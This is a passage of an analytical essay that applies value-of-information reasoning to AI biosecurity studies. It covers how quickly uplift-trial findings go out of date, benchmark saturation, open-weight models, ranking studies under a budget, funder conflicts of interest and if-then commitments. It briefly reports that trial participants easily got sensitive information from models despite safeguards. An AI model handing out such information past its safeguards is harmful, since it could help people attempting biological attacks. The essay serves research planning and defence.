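| Relevance halves every | Results at once | Results after 6 months | Results after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $9.2 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 1 year | $18.5 million | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| 2 years | $36.9 million | $31.1 million | $26.1 million |

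If the findings have a half-life of six months, the study is worth less than its $1.9 million price once the results take more than about 14 months. Most of the value remains even after a one-year delay if the half-life is two years.

A finding might stay fully relevant until a particular model launches and then become useless. The formula is still a reasonable average if nobody knows which model that will be. For example, if a new leading model appears every two months and each has a 20% chance of making the finding obsolete, the finding has about a 50% chance of becoming obsolete within six months.

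Health economists usually assume that a finding keeps its full value for a fixed period, called the time horizon, and then loses all of it. Analysts have used horizons of 5 to 15 years, according to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, a study of a device for repairing aneurysms, used ten years to allow for obsolescence and competing products.

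The choice of time horizon can determine whether research is worth doing. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* estimated the maximum value of another trial at between £37 million and £170 million. Shortening the horizon to two years reduced this to between £8 million and £36 million. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* examined programmes to reduce drinking among HIV patients in East Africa. It found that another trial might be worthwhile if a programme ran for 20 years, but would be worth nothing at the recommended spending thresholds if the programme ran for five or ten.

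Philips, Claxton and Palmer argue in *The Half-Life of Truth* (2008) that a fixed time horizon stands in for future changes in technology, prices and evidence, and that analysts should try to model those changes directly. In their models, the value of information for a whole decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of learning the quantities that current research can measure tended to fall. Similarly, deciding who should have access to the best AI models may become more important as the models improve, while a result about the 2025 models could become less useful.

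The half-life formula is a crude version of their approach. The choice between a half-life and a fixed horizon matters most when results are slow. If the results arrive at once, a fixed horizon of about nine months gives the same total value as a six-month half-life. After a year's delay, the fixed horizon gives zero, while the half-life gives $2.3 million.

### How benchmarks go out of date

A developer can keep a benchmark's scores current by running it on every new model, but the scores can stop helping to answer a useful question, a problem researchers call saturation. Once models outscore experts, the scores are no longer grounds for reassurance, though they can still be used to rank models until they approach 100%.

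By this standard, the Virology Capabilities Test stopped being reassuring in the month it was published, because OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most of the virologists. Researchers can still use it to rank models, since the best scores Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 were only about 60%. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading models already matched or beat experts when the paper came out.

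Righetti notes in his METR article that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months, which makes benchmarks more expensive than they look. A $400,000 benchmark that models beat in three months costs $1.6 million per year of reassurance, not much less than the $1.9 million price of a trial that stays relevant for a year.

Researchers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Models scored 26% to 46% lower on *LABBench2* (2026) than on its predecessor, LAB-Bench, partly because they had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. The lower scores do not mean the models are safer, and someone has to test experts on the new questions before anyone can say what score would be reassuring.

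### Why reassuring results expire sooner

Evidence that a model gives no uplift usually goes out of date sooner than evidence that it does. Later models tend to be at least as capable, so they will probably help novices make a virus if an earlier model did, and may start to help if it didn't.

A reassuring result can go out of date even without a new general-purpose model. Righetti points out that other developers may take months to build tools that make an existing model more useful. According to Hong and colleagues, newer systems designed for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the tasks where chatbots misled the trial's participants. People are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

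In the safeguard example, a reassuring result lowers the probability that AI raises the risk a lot from 20% to about 5%. Suppose each new leading model has a 10% chance of raising the risk a lot if the earlier ones did not. After three more models, the probability is about 31%, above the 29% at which the government should adopt the safeguard. An alarming result would have raised the probability to two thirds, and new models would only raise it further.

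This difference affects who should pay for a study. A government benefits only from a result that would change what it does, which means an alarm if it has not adopted the safeguard and reassurance if it has. With starting probabilities of 20% and 50%, the same study is worth $12.8 million a year to the first government and $8 million a year to the second. If alarms have a half-life of two years, reassurance has a half-life of six months, and the results take six months to arrive, the study's total value is $31 million to the first government and $2.9 million to the second.

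Large AI developers are in the second government's position on novice uplift because they already take precautions against it. By the time a reassuring trial could justify relaxing those precautions, most customers would be using newer models.

An alarm can also lose value while remaining true. If the first government would have adopted the safeguard anyway a year after the trial began, the study brings that decision forward by only six months, and its total value falls from $31 million to about $5 million.

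Nobody has measured how quickly a reassuring result goes out of date. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for repeats of the trial rise so slowly that, if they are right, the 2025 result will stay current for years. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so a funder should also check whether a study would be worth its cost if its findings had a half-life of six months.

#### Exceptions

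A newer model can have more knowledge than its predecessor but give less help because it refuses more requests. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from mid-2025 models despite the safeguards. Repeating the trial with a model that has stronger safeguards might show less uplift. Stronger safeguards would make less difference to a repeat of the Active Site trial, because the team turned off the safety classifiers.

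Uplift can also fall because other online resources improve. Better instructional videos, for example, would help people without AI and could narrow the gap between them and people with AI, without making anyone safer.

A positive result from a small trial may also be due to chance. If so, it gives no reason to expect the same effect from later models, so an alarming result is worth repeating if it would justify an expensive safeguard.

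Some reassuring results stay valid longer than others. If novices failed because they could not learn a manual skill from text, a better chatbot might not help them much. The Active Site result is less likely to last, because bad advice from the models contributed to the novices' failures. A reassuring result also continues to apply to models weaker than those tested.

### Designs that last longer

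#### The internet-only baseline

The success rate of people without AI does not depend on which models are current, so it should stay useful longer than a trial's other results. But the internet now contains a lot of AI, including the AI-written search summaries that Hong and colleagues had to block for the internet-only group. In a few years, an internet without AI may not resemble anything an attacker would use. It would still be a useful fixed baseline for measuring change, much as OpenAI's framework compares models with the tools available in 2021.

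The existing baseline is also imprecise. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group completed the core tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 15%. A repeat trial could save money by assigning most participants to the AI group, but it should keep a small internet-only group to check that the new recruits are similar to the old ones.

#### The same tasks

Reusing the tasks makes it easier to attribute a change in the success rate to AI and saves much of the design work. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its method. The scoring has to stay the same too. On the second day of their 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for moving on from the warm-up task. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, they also lowered the threshold for producing a virus. A repeat should apply the final standards from the start. The team should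 also vary the details of the tasks, in case newer models have learned from the published paper.

#### A trial that stays open

Simply letting participants use new models as they come out provides little evidence about those models. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, but only 11% of participants used it. For periods when people need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting new participants and observe how they do with the latest models.

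A continuous trial would detect a large jump much sooner than a small one. Suppose ten people with AI and ten without it start each month. It would take 16 months to recruit the 160 people per group needed to detect a rise from 6.6% to 16.6%, and the models the first participants used would be old by then. But if a new model raised the success rate to 50%, there would be a 95% chance that at least three of the next month's ten people with AI succeeded.

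If AI made no difference, about 2% of monthly groups would still have three or more successes, and the chance of at least one such false alarm over a year would be 26%. The researchers should therefore treat the first alarm as a reason to recruit more people quickly, not as a final result.

#### Linking benchmarks to laboratory results

The most durable finding might be a reliable relationship between benchmark scores and success in the laboratory. A developer could then test a new model in a few days and estimate how much it would help a novice. Suppose this finding were worth only $4 million a year, because the estimates are less accurate than a trial, but its value had a half-life of two years. If it took a year to produce, it would be worth about $8 million in total. The study worth $12.8 million a year, with a six-month half-life and the same delay, would be worth $2.3 million in total.

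Only one large trial is available so far to estimate the relationship, and its participants could switch freely between models with different scores. A better design would assign each person a single model and include an older, weaker model as well as the latest. METR describes adding a model as straightforward once researchers have recruited participants, although splitting them among more models leaves fewer people to test each one. The benchmark must also have room for higher scores. A relationship based on today's models could fail for a much more capable one, so researchers would need to keep checking it with new trials.

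### Trials every six months

Righetti recommends this kind of checking in his article for METR. He thinks a trial for every model release is infeasible, so he proposes trials perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, to validate the benchmarks that developers run in between.

In the safeguard example, a second trial each year is hard to justify. Suppose a result's relevance halves every six months, each trial takes eight months from start to publication, as Active Site's did, and each new result replaces the last. Running one trial a year would be worth about $2.7 million a year, and running two would be worth about $3.7 million. The second trial adds about $0.9 million, less than half of what the Active Site trial cost.

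Publishing faster would help more. Cutting the delay from eight months to four would raise the value of annual trials from $2.7 million to $4.4 million a year, and the value of the extra trial to about $1.5 million. The extra trial could then be worth more than it costs, because a permanent team would not have to design everything again. Researchers could save time by giving developers and agencies the main success rates as soon as those are checked, and finishing the full paper later.

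The case for six-monthly trials is stronger when more depends on the decision. If a trial were worth $50 million a year, as it is under some assumptions about the $2.5 billion safeguard, the second trial would add about $3.6 million even with an eight-month delay.

Righetti's proposal requires that the decision to release a model be meaningfully reversible. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add stronger safeguards if a trial shows they are needed. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

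His own estimates suggest that the wait could lead to many deaths. If a trial started every six months, a dangerous new model would be available for an average of three months before the next trial began, and for another eight before the results came out. In his model of lone attackers, AI that passed the laboratory and practical tests would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year without added safeguards, or about 11,000 over those eleven months. Strengthening safeguards after that would not undo the advice people had already received.

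Righetti also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because building and testing them can take months. A developer with a tested filter could turn it on as soon as a benchmark or an early laboratory result looked worrying, then use the full trial to decide whether to leave it on.

#### Open weights

Regular trials are much less useful for a model whose weights are public. Reflection AI cannot recall Beam if someone finds a problem in six months, although a government could still respond, for example by tightening DNA screening. A reassuring result has to hold for as long as people keep copies of the model, and those people can make it more dangerous in the meantime. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), comparing a model with existing tools at release does not settle how much harm it could do later, because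 further training can weaken its protections. The framework recommends retesting after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. A developer can retest after its own changes but may never learn about changes other people make.

One solution is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers until a trial is complete, then publish the weights. Until publication, the developer can still reverse its decision to release the model. However, the wait could put a small company at a commercial disadvantage, and people could still improve the model after its release.

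A cheaper option is to use trials of other companies' models. If novices got no significant help from the strongest closed model with its safeguards off, they would probably get little from a weaker open model released a year later. The open model's developer would still need to show that its model was weaker at the relevant tasks, even after further training, and that the trial was large enough to rule out an uplift that mattered. Regular trials of the leading closed models would therefore be useful to every developer that publishes weights, and those developers could reasonably share the cost.

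## Comparing the candidates and dividing a budget

Even if developers share the cost of regular trials, an outside funder still has to weigh those trials against other kinds of study. The table compares six studies that a funder could start in early 2027. Entries that name a source are published figures, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Study | Decision it could change | Likely size of the change | Cost | Time to a result | Information hazard | Shelf life |
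|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the novice wet-lab trial | Whether a government adopts an expensive safeguard | Very large, but unlikely | METR: $1.9 million for the first trial | Hong and colleagues: 8 months for the first trial | Low | About a year |
| Pilot trial with experts | Whether a model needs protections against novel weapons | Large | $1 million | A year | Medium | About a year, longer for the design |
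| New benchmark | Which models need a fuller test | Small | METR: $0.4 million to $2.9 million | 6 to 12 months to build, days to run | Low if the questions stay private | METR: models beat most within months |
| Forecasting survey | Which study to fund, and what result should cause alarm | Small | $0.2 million | 3 months | Low | About a year |
| Audit of DNA screening | How strict NIST's standards should be | Medium | $0.5 million | 6 months | Low, or high if it names suppliers | About two years |
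| Better misuse records | How much monitoring a developer needs | Medium | $0.5 million | A year | Low | Two years or more |

Only the trial and the benchmark have published costs. The other costs are guesses based on the size of similar grants. For example, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year.

The hazard entries assume that researchers use harmless tasks and publish only totals. Even then, the expert pilot would probably need legal advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish the results, could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The other studies need less scrutiny. NTI's guidance for research funders begins with a rapid screen and reserves detailed assessment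 for the proposals that look riskier.

### A rough ranking

To rank the studies, a funder also needs to estimate how likely each one is to produce a result that should change the decision, how likely the decision-maker is to act on it, and how much better the outcome would then be. Amounts in the next table are in millions of dollars, and gains are totals over each finding's shelf life. Every input is a judgement except the costs of the trial and the benchmark.

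| Study | Chance of a result that should change the decision | Chance that the decision-maker acts | Gain | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of DNA screening | 30% | 50% | 40 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Better misuse records | 20% | 30% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Pilot trial with experts | 10% | 30% | 100 | 3.0 | 1.5, including 0.5 for expected harm | 1.5 |
| Repeat of the novice trial | 5% | 5% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
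| New benchmark | 10% | 20% | 50 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Forecasting survey | 20% | 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The row for the novice trial uses the earlier example of a $2.5 billion safeguard that a government would adopt only if a quarter of the AI group succeeded. The gain of $1 billion a year comes from the forecasters' answers, and the total assumes that the finding's relevance halves about every 13 months. The audit would be worth $12 million to an agency that was certain to act on it, which is close to the $11 million a year for testing a filter in an earlier example. The estimates in the other rows have less support.

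Suppose the funder has $3 million. It could pay for everything except the novice trial for $2.6 million, with a total net value of $9.8 million. If it funded the trial, it would have enough left for only the audit and the misuse records, and the total net value would be $8.0 million. On these figures, it should leave out the trial.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that order:

| Changed assumption | Net value before | Net value after |
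|---|---|---|
| The government is 10% likely to act on the novice trial | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| The government is 50% likely to act on the novice trial | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| The novice trial's relevance halves every six months | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| The novice trial's relevance halves every two years | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| NIST has nearly settled its standards, so it is only 5% likely to act on the audit | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| The expert pilot raises the chance of a $1 trillion event by 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 2 million | 1.5 | 0 |
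| The benchmark costs as much as LAB-Bench | 0.6 | −1.9 |

The government's chance of acting matters most. If it were 10% instead of 5%, the $3 million would do more good with the novice trial included, and no published evidence shows which figure is right. The audit ranks first only if its results arrive before NIST settles its standards. A few conversations with officials before the funder spends anything could improve the ranking more than a better estimate of a trial's cost.

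### Why the values do not add up

The totals for the $3 million budget are too simple because studies can overlap, as separate unknowns can. In the invented safeguard example, a second, independent study of equal accuracy costs $1.9 million but raises the EVSI by only $0.32 million, from $12.8 million to $13.12 million.

The second study adds so little because it seldom changes what the government does. If the first study raises an alarm, the government adopts the safeguard whatever the second one finds. The second matters only if it raises an alarm when the first did not, which happens about 10% of the time. The probability that AI raises the risk a lot is then about 31%, barely above the 29% at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile. A second study that shared the first one's faults, such as unrepresentative recruits, would add even less.

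*Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the marginal value of a second piece of information as the value of having both minus the value of having only the first. A funder should therefore rerank the remaining studies after each choice by the value each would add to those already chosen.

Some studies make each other more valuable. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that if no possible result from one source of information would change the decision, that source cannot reduce the value of another. In the paper's example, a source that was worth nothing alone raised the value of a second source by 25%. It made one of three possibilities less likely, and the second source could resolve most of the remaining doubt.

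Shah and colleagues also show that the same two sources can raise or lower each other's value, depending on what the decision-maker already believes. Under one set of initial beliefs, the first source made the second 2.25 times as valuable, because each could lead the decision-maker to a different alternative. Under another set, both sources helped to settle the same choice, and the second lost about 96% of its value once the decision-maker had the first.

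By this reasoning, the novice trial and the expert pilot would overlap if a developer would add the same filter after an alarming result from either. They would overlap less if one informed protections against known weapons and the other informed protections against novel weapons.

Studies of separate barriers to an attack are more likely to complement each other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that large gains at the early, informational stages may hardly affect the risk unless AI also helps with the later, practical stages. A high benchmark score and a successful wet-lab trial might therefore together justify a safeguard that neither would justify alone. The paper adds that a barrier protects less if attackers can take another route, so researchers studying one barrier should also look for ways around it.

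### When the cheap study should come first

Suppose a quick benchmark costs $0.5 million. It would raise an alarm 95% of the time if AI raises the risk a lot, and 60% of the time if it does not. In the safeguard example, the benchmark is worth nothing alone, because an alarm would raise the government's estimate only from 20% to about 28%, just short of the threshold for acting. But it can still be a good first step if the government pays for the $1.9 million study only after the benchmark raises an alarm, and adopts the safeguard only if the study raises one too:

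1. The benchmark raises an alarm 67% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.67 × 1.9 = $1.77 million.
2. Both raise a correct alarm 15.2% of the time and a false one 4.8% of the time. The value is 0.152 × 100 − 0.048 × 40 = $13.28 million.
3. The net value is about $11.5 million, compared with $10.9 million for the study alone.

The benchmark adds more to the EVSI than a second accurate study would, and a third of the time it saves the cost of the first accurate study. But a cheap test should usually go first only if it is also fast, because the benchmark's advantage is small and would disappear if waiting for it delayed the safeguard by more than about 17 days.

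Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend a similar sequence for the tests that the European Union requires of AI developers. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires these tests to be proportionate, so a regulator should not insist on one if a less burdensome test would be as informative. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with low-burden methods such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails, that may be enough to rule out a high risk. If the result is unclear or worrying, the regulator moves on to longer and more realistic tests. They acknowledge that how to weigh a test's informational value against its burden is an open problem.

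Leading models now pass the cheap biology tests, so using those tests as a screen saves nothing, because the funder always has to pay for the next study as well. This is the best argument for a new benchmark, even though the benchmark's net value in the ranking is low. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies are the strongest evidence but treats them as part of a hierarchy. SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in this argument, but the calculation above supports the argument if the new benchmark is hard enough.

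A forecasting survey about a trial has to come before the trial, because forecasters who know the result can no longer say what they would have expected. Recruitment and ethical approval for a trial are slow, but a funder can start them while waiting for the results of a cheaper study. This limits the delay and still lets the funder cancel the most expensive part of the trial.

A funder can also divide one large trial into stages and stop when more data would not be worth the cost. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* applies this idea to three completed medical trials. The expected net benefit was at most 6.7% higher than with the original design, and in two of the three trials, the option to stop early contributed less than 1%. Stopping early might help more in biosecurity, where a new AI model can make the rest of a trial less relevant,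 but nobody seems to have tested this.

### How funders choose

The largest new public commitment, £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that the British government announced in October 2026, is mainly for protection. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support.

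The description does not explain how the lab will choose its projects. Value-of-information analysis would cover only part of that choice, because a new vaccine or detector is useful regardless of what anyone learns from developing it. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the wider package includes £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute's money is not only for biology.

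The AI Security Institute also gives grants through its *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks for "clear pathways to impact" and research that would not happen without the grant. In another round, the institute received more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers helped shortlist 82, an expert panel judged those on merit and potential impact, and the institute chose 20.

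Developers fund research through the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Its 2024 call for biosecurity proposals listed eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. The ethics criterion requires a plan for handling dangerous findings, including unexpected ones. The call's limit of $600,000 and one year could have covered most of the six studies, but not a repeat of the $1.9 million trial. The fund later gave more than $5 million to 11 projects across several areas of AI safety, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

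Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend more than $100 million on biosecurity in 2026. For AI and biology, its *Request for Proposals* prioritizes safeguards, including tests of whether attackers could get past them, and evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action". Its examples include studies of whether models help experts and of how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. The request also covers protective equipment and clean air. Open Philanthropy's older *Request for Proposals* for new benchmarks asked for tests hard enough to resist saturation, so that a high score would be strong evidence of danger.

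None of these published criteria includes a formal value-of-information analysis. Coefficient Giving's come closest, because an evaluation that prompts action changes a decision. But a funder also needs to know how likely an alarming result is. A test may be worth very little if it has almost no chance of producing an alarming result, even if such a result would certainly prompt action.

Researchers who set priorities for the field have mostly used scores. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of AI research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two ratings. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came second, with 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, apparently from only three respondents. The score doesn't account for whether more evidence would change what anyone does, so an area where it wouldn't could still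 rank high.

Formal analysis is uncommon in medicine too. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* reviewed how researchers set priorities and found that only six studies (8%) used quantitative approaches, which include value of information. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, complain that the usual reliance on consensus lacks transparency and may give special interests too much influence. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* reports that some large health funders had become more interested in value of information by then.

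A biosecurity funder could adopt the most useful part of the method without any mathematics by requiring every applicant to name a decision, who makes it, and a study result that would change the decision.

### When people are scarcer than money

If skilled people are scarcer than money, as Righetti argues in his article for METR, a funder may need to plan around their time rather than around money. The novice trial and the expert pilot would probably compete for the same few teams, so a funder that paid for both in one year might get neither on time.

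A funder can account for this shortage by dividing each study's net value by the person-years it needs. If a repeat of the novice trial needed four person-years, a little less than the first one took, its net value of $0.6 million would come to $150,000 per person-year. The repeat would not be worth doing if these people could each contribute more than that per year, beyond their salaries, by working on something else. The audit would need less of their time, so accounting for the shortage puts it further ahead.

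Over several years, the shortage is a reason to attract and train people, which Coefficient Giving already treats as a separate category. A new team's first trial may then be worth funding for the experience the team gains, even if the result alone would not justify the cost.

### When the developers pay

AI developers have an interest in the results of the studies they fund. A reassuring result could save them from adding safeguards that annoy customers, and an alarming one could support regulations that burden their smaller competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, has managed the AI Safety Fund directly since June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, its previous administrator, announced that it was closing (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*).

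The fund promises that critical views of its donors will not count against an applicant. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded the Active Site trial, and the forum's *Latest from the FMF* said that an independent advisory board would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. That protects the public from dangerous findings, but the board could also delay embarrassing ones. An advance promise to publish the main success rates would help here too.

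Suspicion about who funded a study can lower its value even if its results are sound. If an agency were half as likely to act on the expert pilot because a developer had paid for it, the pilot's net value would fall from $1.5 million to zero. A foundation or government could avoid that loss by paying for the pilot instead. Developers could also contribute to a common fund and let outsiders choose the studies and researchers.

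The AI Biosecurity Lab has a milder version of the same problem. Up to two thirds of its announced support comes from two companies, largely as credits for their own models. This matters less for vaccine research than for a study of whether those models are dangerous. The government can leave that kind of study to the AI Security Institute.

### Research or protection now

Another objection is that funders would do more good by spending the money on safeguards now. Dettman and colleagues argue that researchers have done significant work to evaluate the risk, but that practical measures against it remain underdeveloped.

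Comparing returns per dollar helps show how strong this objection is. In the invented example, the safeguard costs $50 million and averts $38 million in losses on average, so buying it without a study loses money. The first study returns about $6.70 per dollar. Suppose the funder could also buy protective masks that avert $3 of losses per dollar. With $10 million, it should spend $1.9 million on the first study and $8.1 million on masks. It should not buy the second study, which returns only 17 cents per dollar. If the masks averted $7 per dollar, the funder should spend the whole budget on them.

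These returns are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. But the example shows why a sensible budget usually includes both studies and masks. The first good study of an important question can be worth far more than its price, but the value of further studies falls quickly. The return on masks falls more slowly, because millions of people could use them.

Protection should come before research when the protection is cheap, would be worthwhile after any plausible result, or takes years to put in place. Research should come first when a safeguard is expensive or when it is unclear which of several safeguards works. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND workshop in January 2026 whose 22 participants drew up a range of measures and listed the ways each might fail. A funder who puts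 research first could turn such a list into tests of the measures that governments are about to buy.

### Agreeing in advance what each result will trigger

The novice trial could bring a gain of $1 billion but has a net value of only $0.6 million, partly because the government would probably ignore the result. Raising the chance that the government acts on it from 5% to 50% would be worth $22.5 million, more than all six studies together. One way to do this is to have the government agree, before the study begins, how it will respond to each result.

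RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative brought together about 25 specialists in Paris in February 2025. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports strong support for "if-then" frameworks, which link concrete triggers to responses agreed beforehand. Participants thought these could work even where nobody can fully quantify the risk. The US National Academies also recommended an if-then approach over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks, according to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025).

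Open Philanthropy pointed out that people with different expectations about AI can accept the same commitment. Someone who is sure a trial will find nothing gives up little by promising to act if it finds a lot.

The trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose a repeat of the novice trial again has 77 people in the AI group, and the government wants to act if the true success rate is 25%. If the trigger were 25% of the group, or 20 successes, a true rate of 25% would still produce a result below the trigger more than half the time. With a trigger of 12 successes, the government would act about 98% of the time if the true rate were 25%. If the true rate were 7%, there would be a false alarm less than 1% of the time. The best trigger also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

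Most such agreements would be hard to enforce. Governments change, and a developer can reword its thresholds, as Anthropic did with CB-2. New evidence might also make the agreed response a bad idea, so an agreement could let the decision-maker depart from it after publishing the reasons. Even a weak agreement can be worth having. If it raised the government's chance of acting only from 5% to 10%, it would double the trial's value from $2.5 million to $5 million.

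Funders have the most influence before they pay. A funder could cover the design and the pilot, then release the money for the main trial only after an agency or developer has signed an agreement naming a result that would change its decision. If no decision-maker will name one, the main trial is probably not worth paying for, and the funder will have found this out after paying only for the design and pilot.
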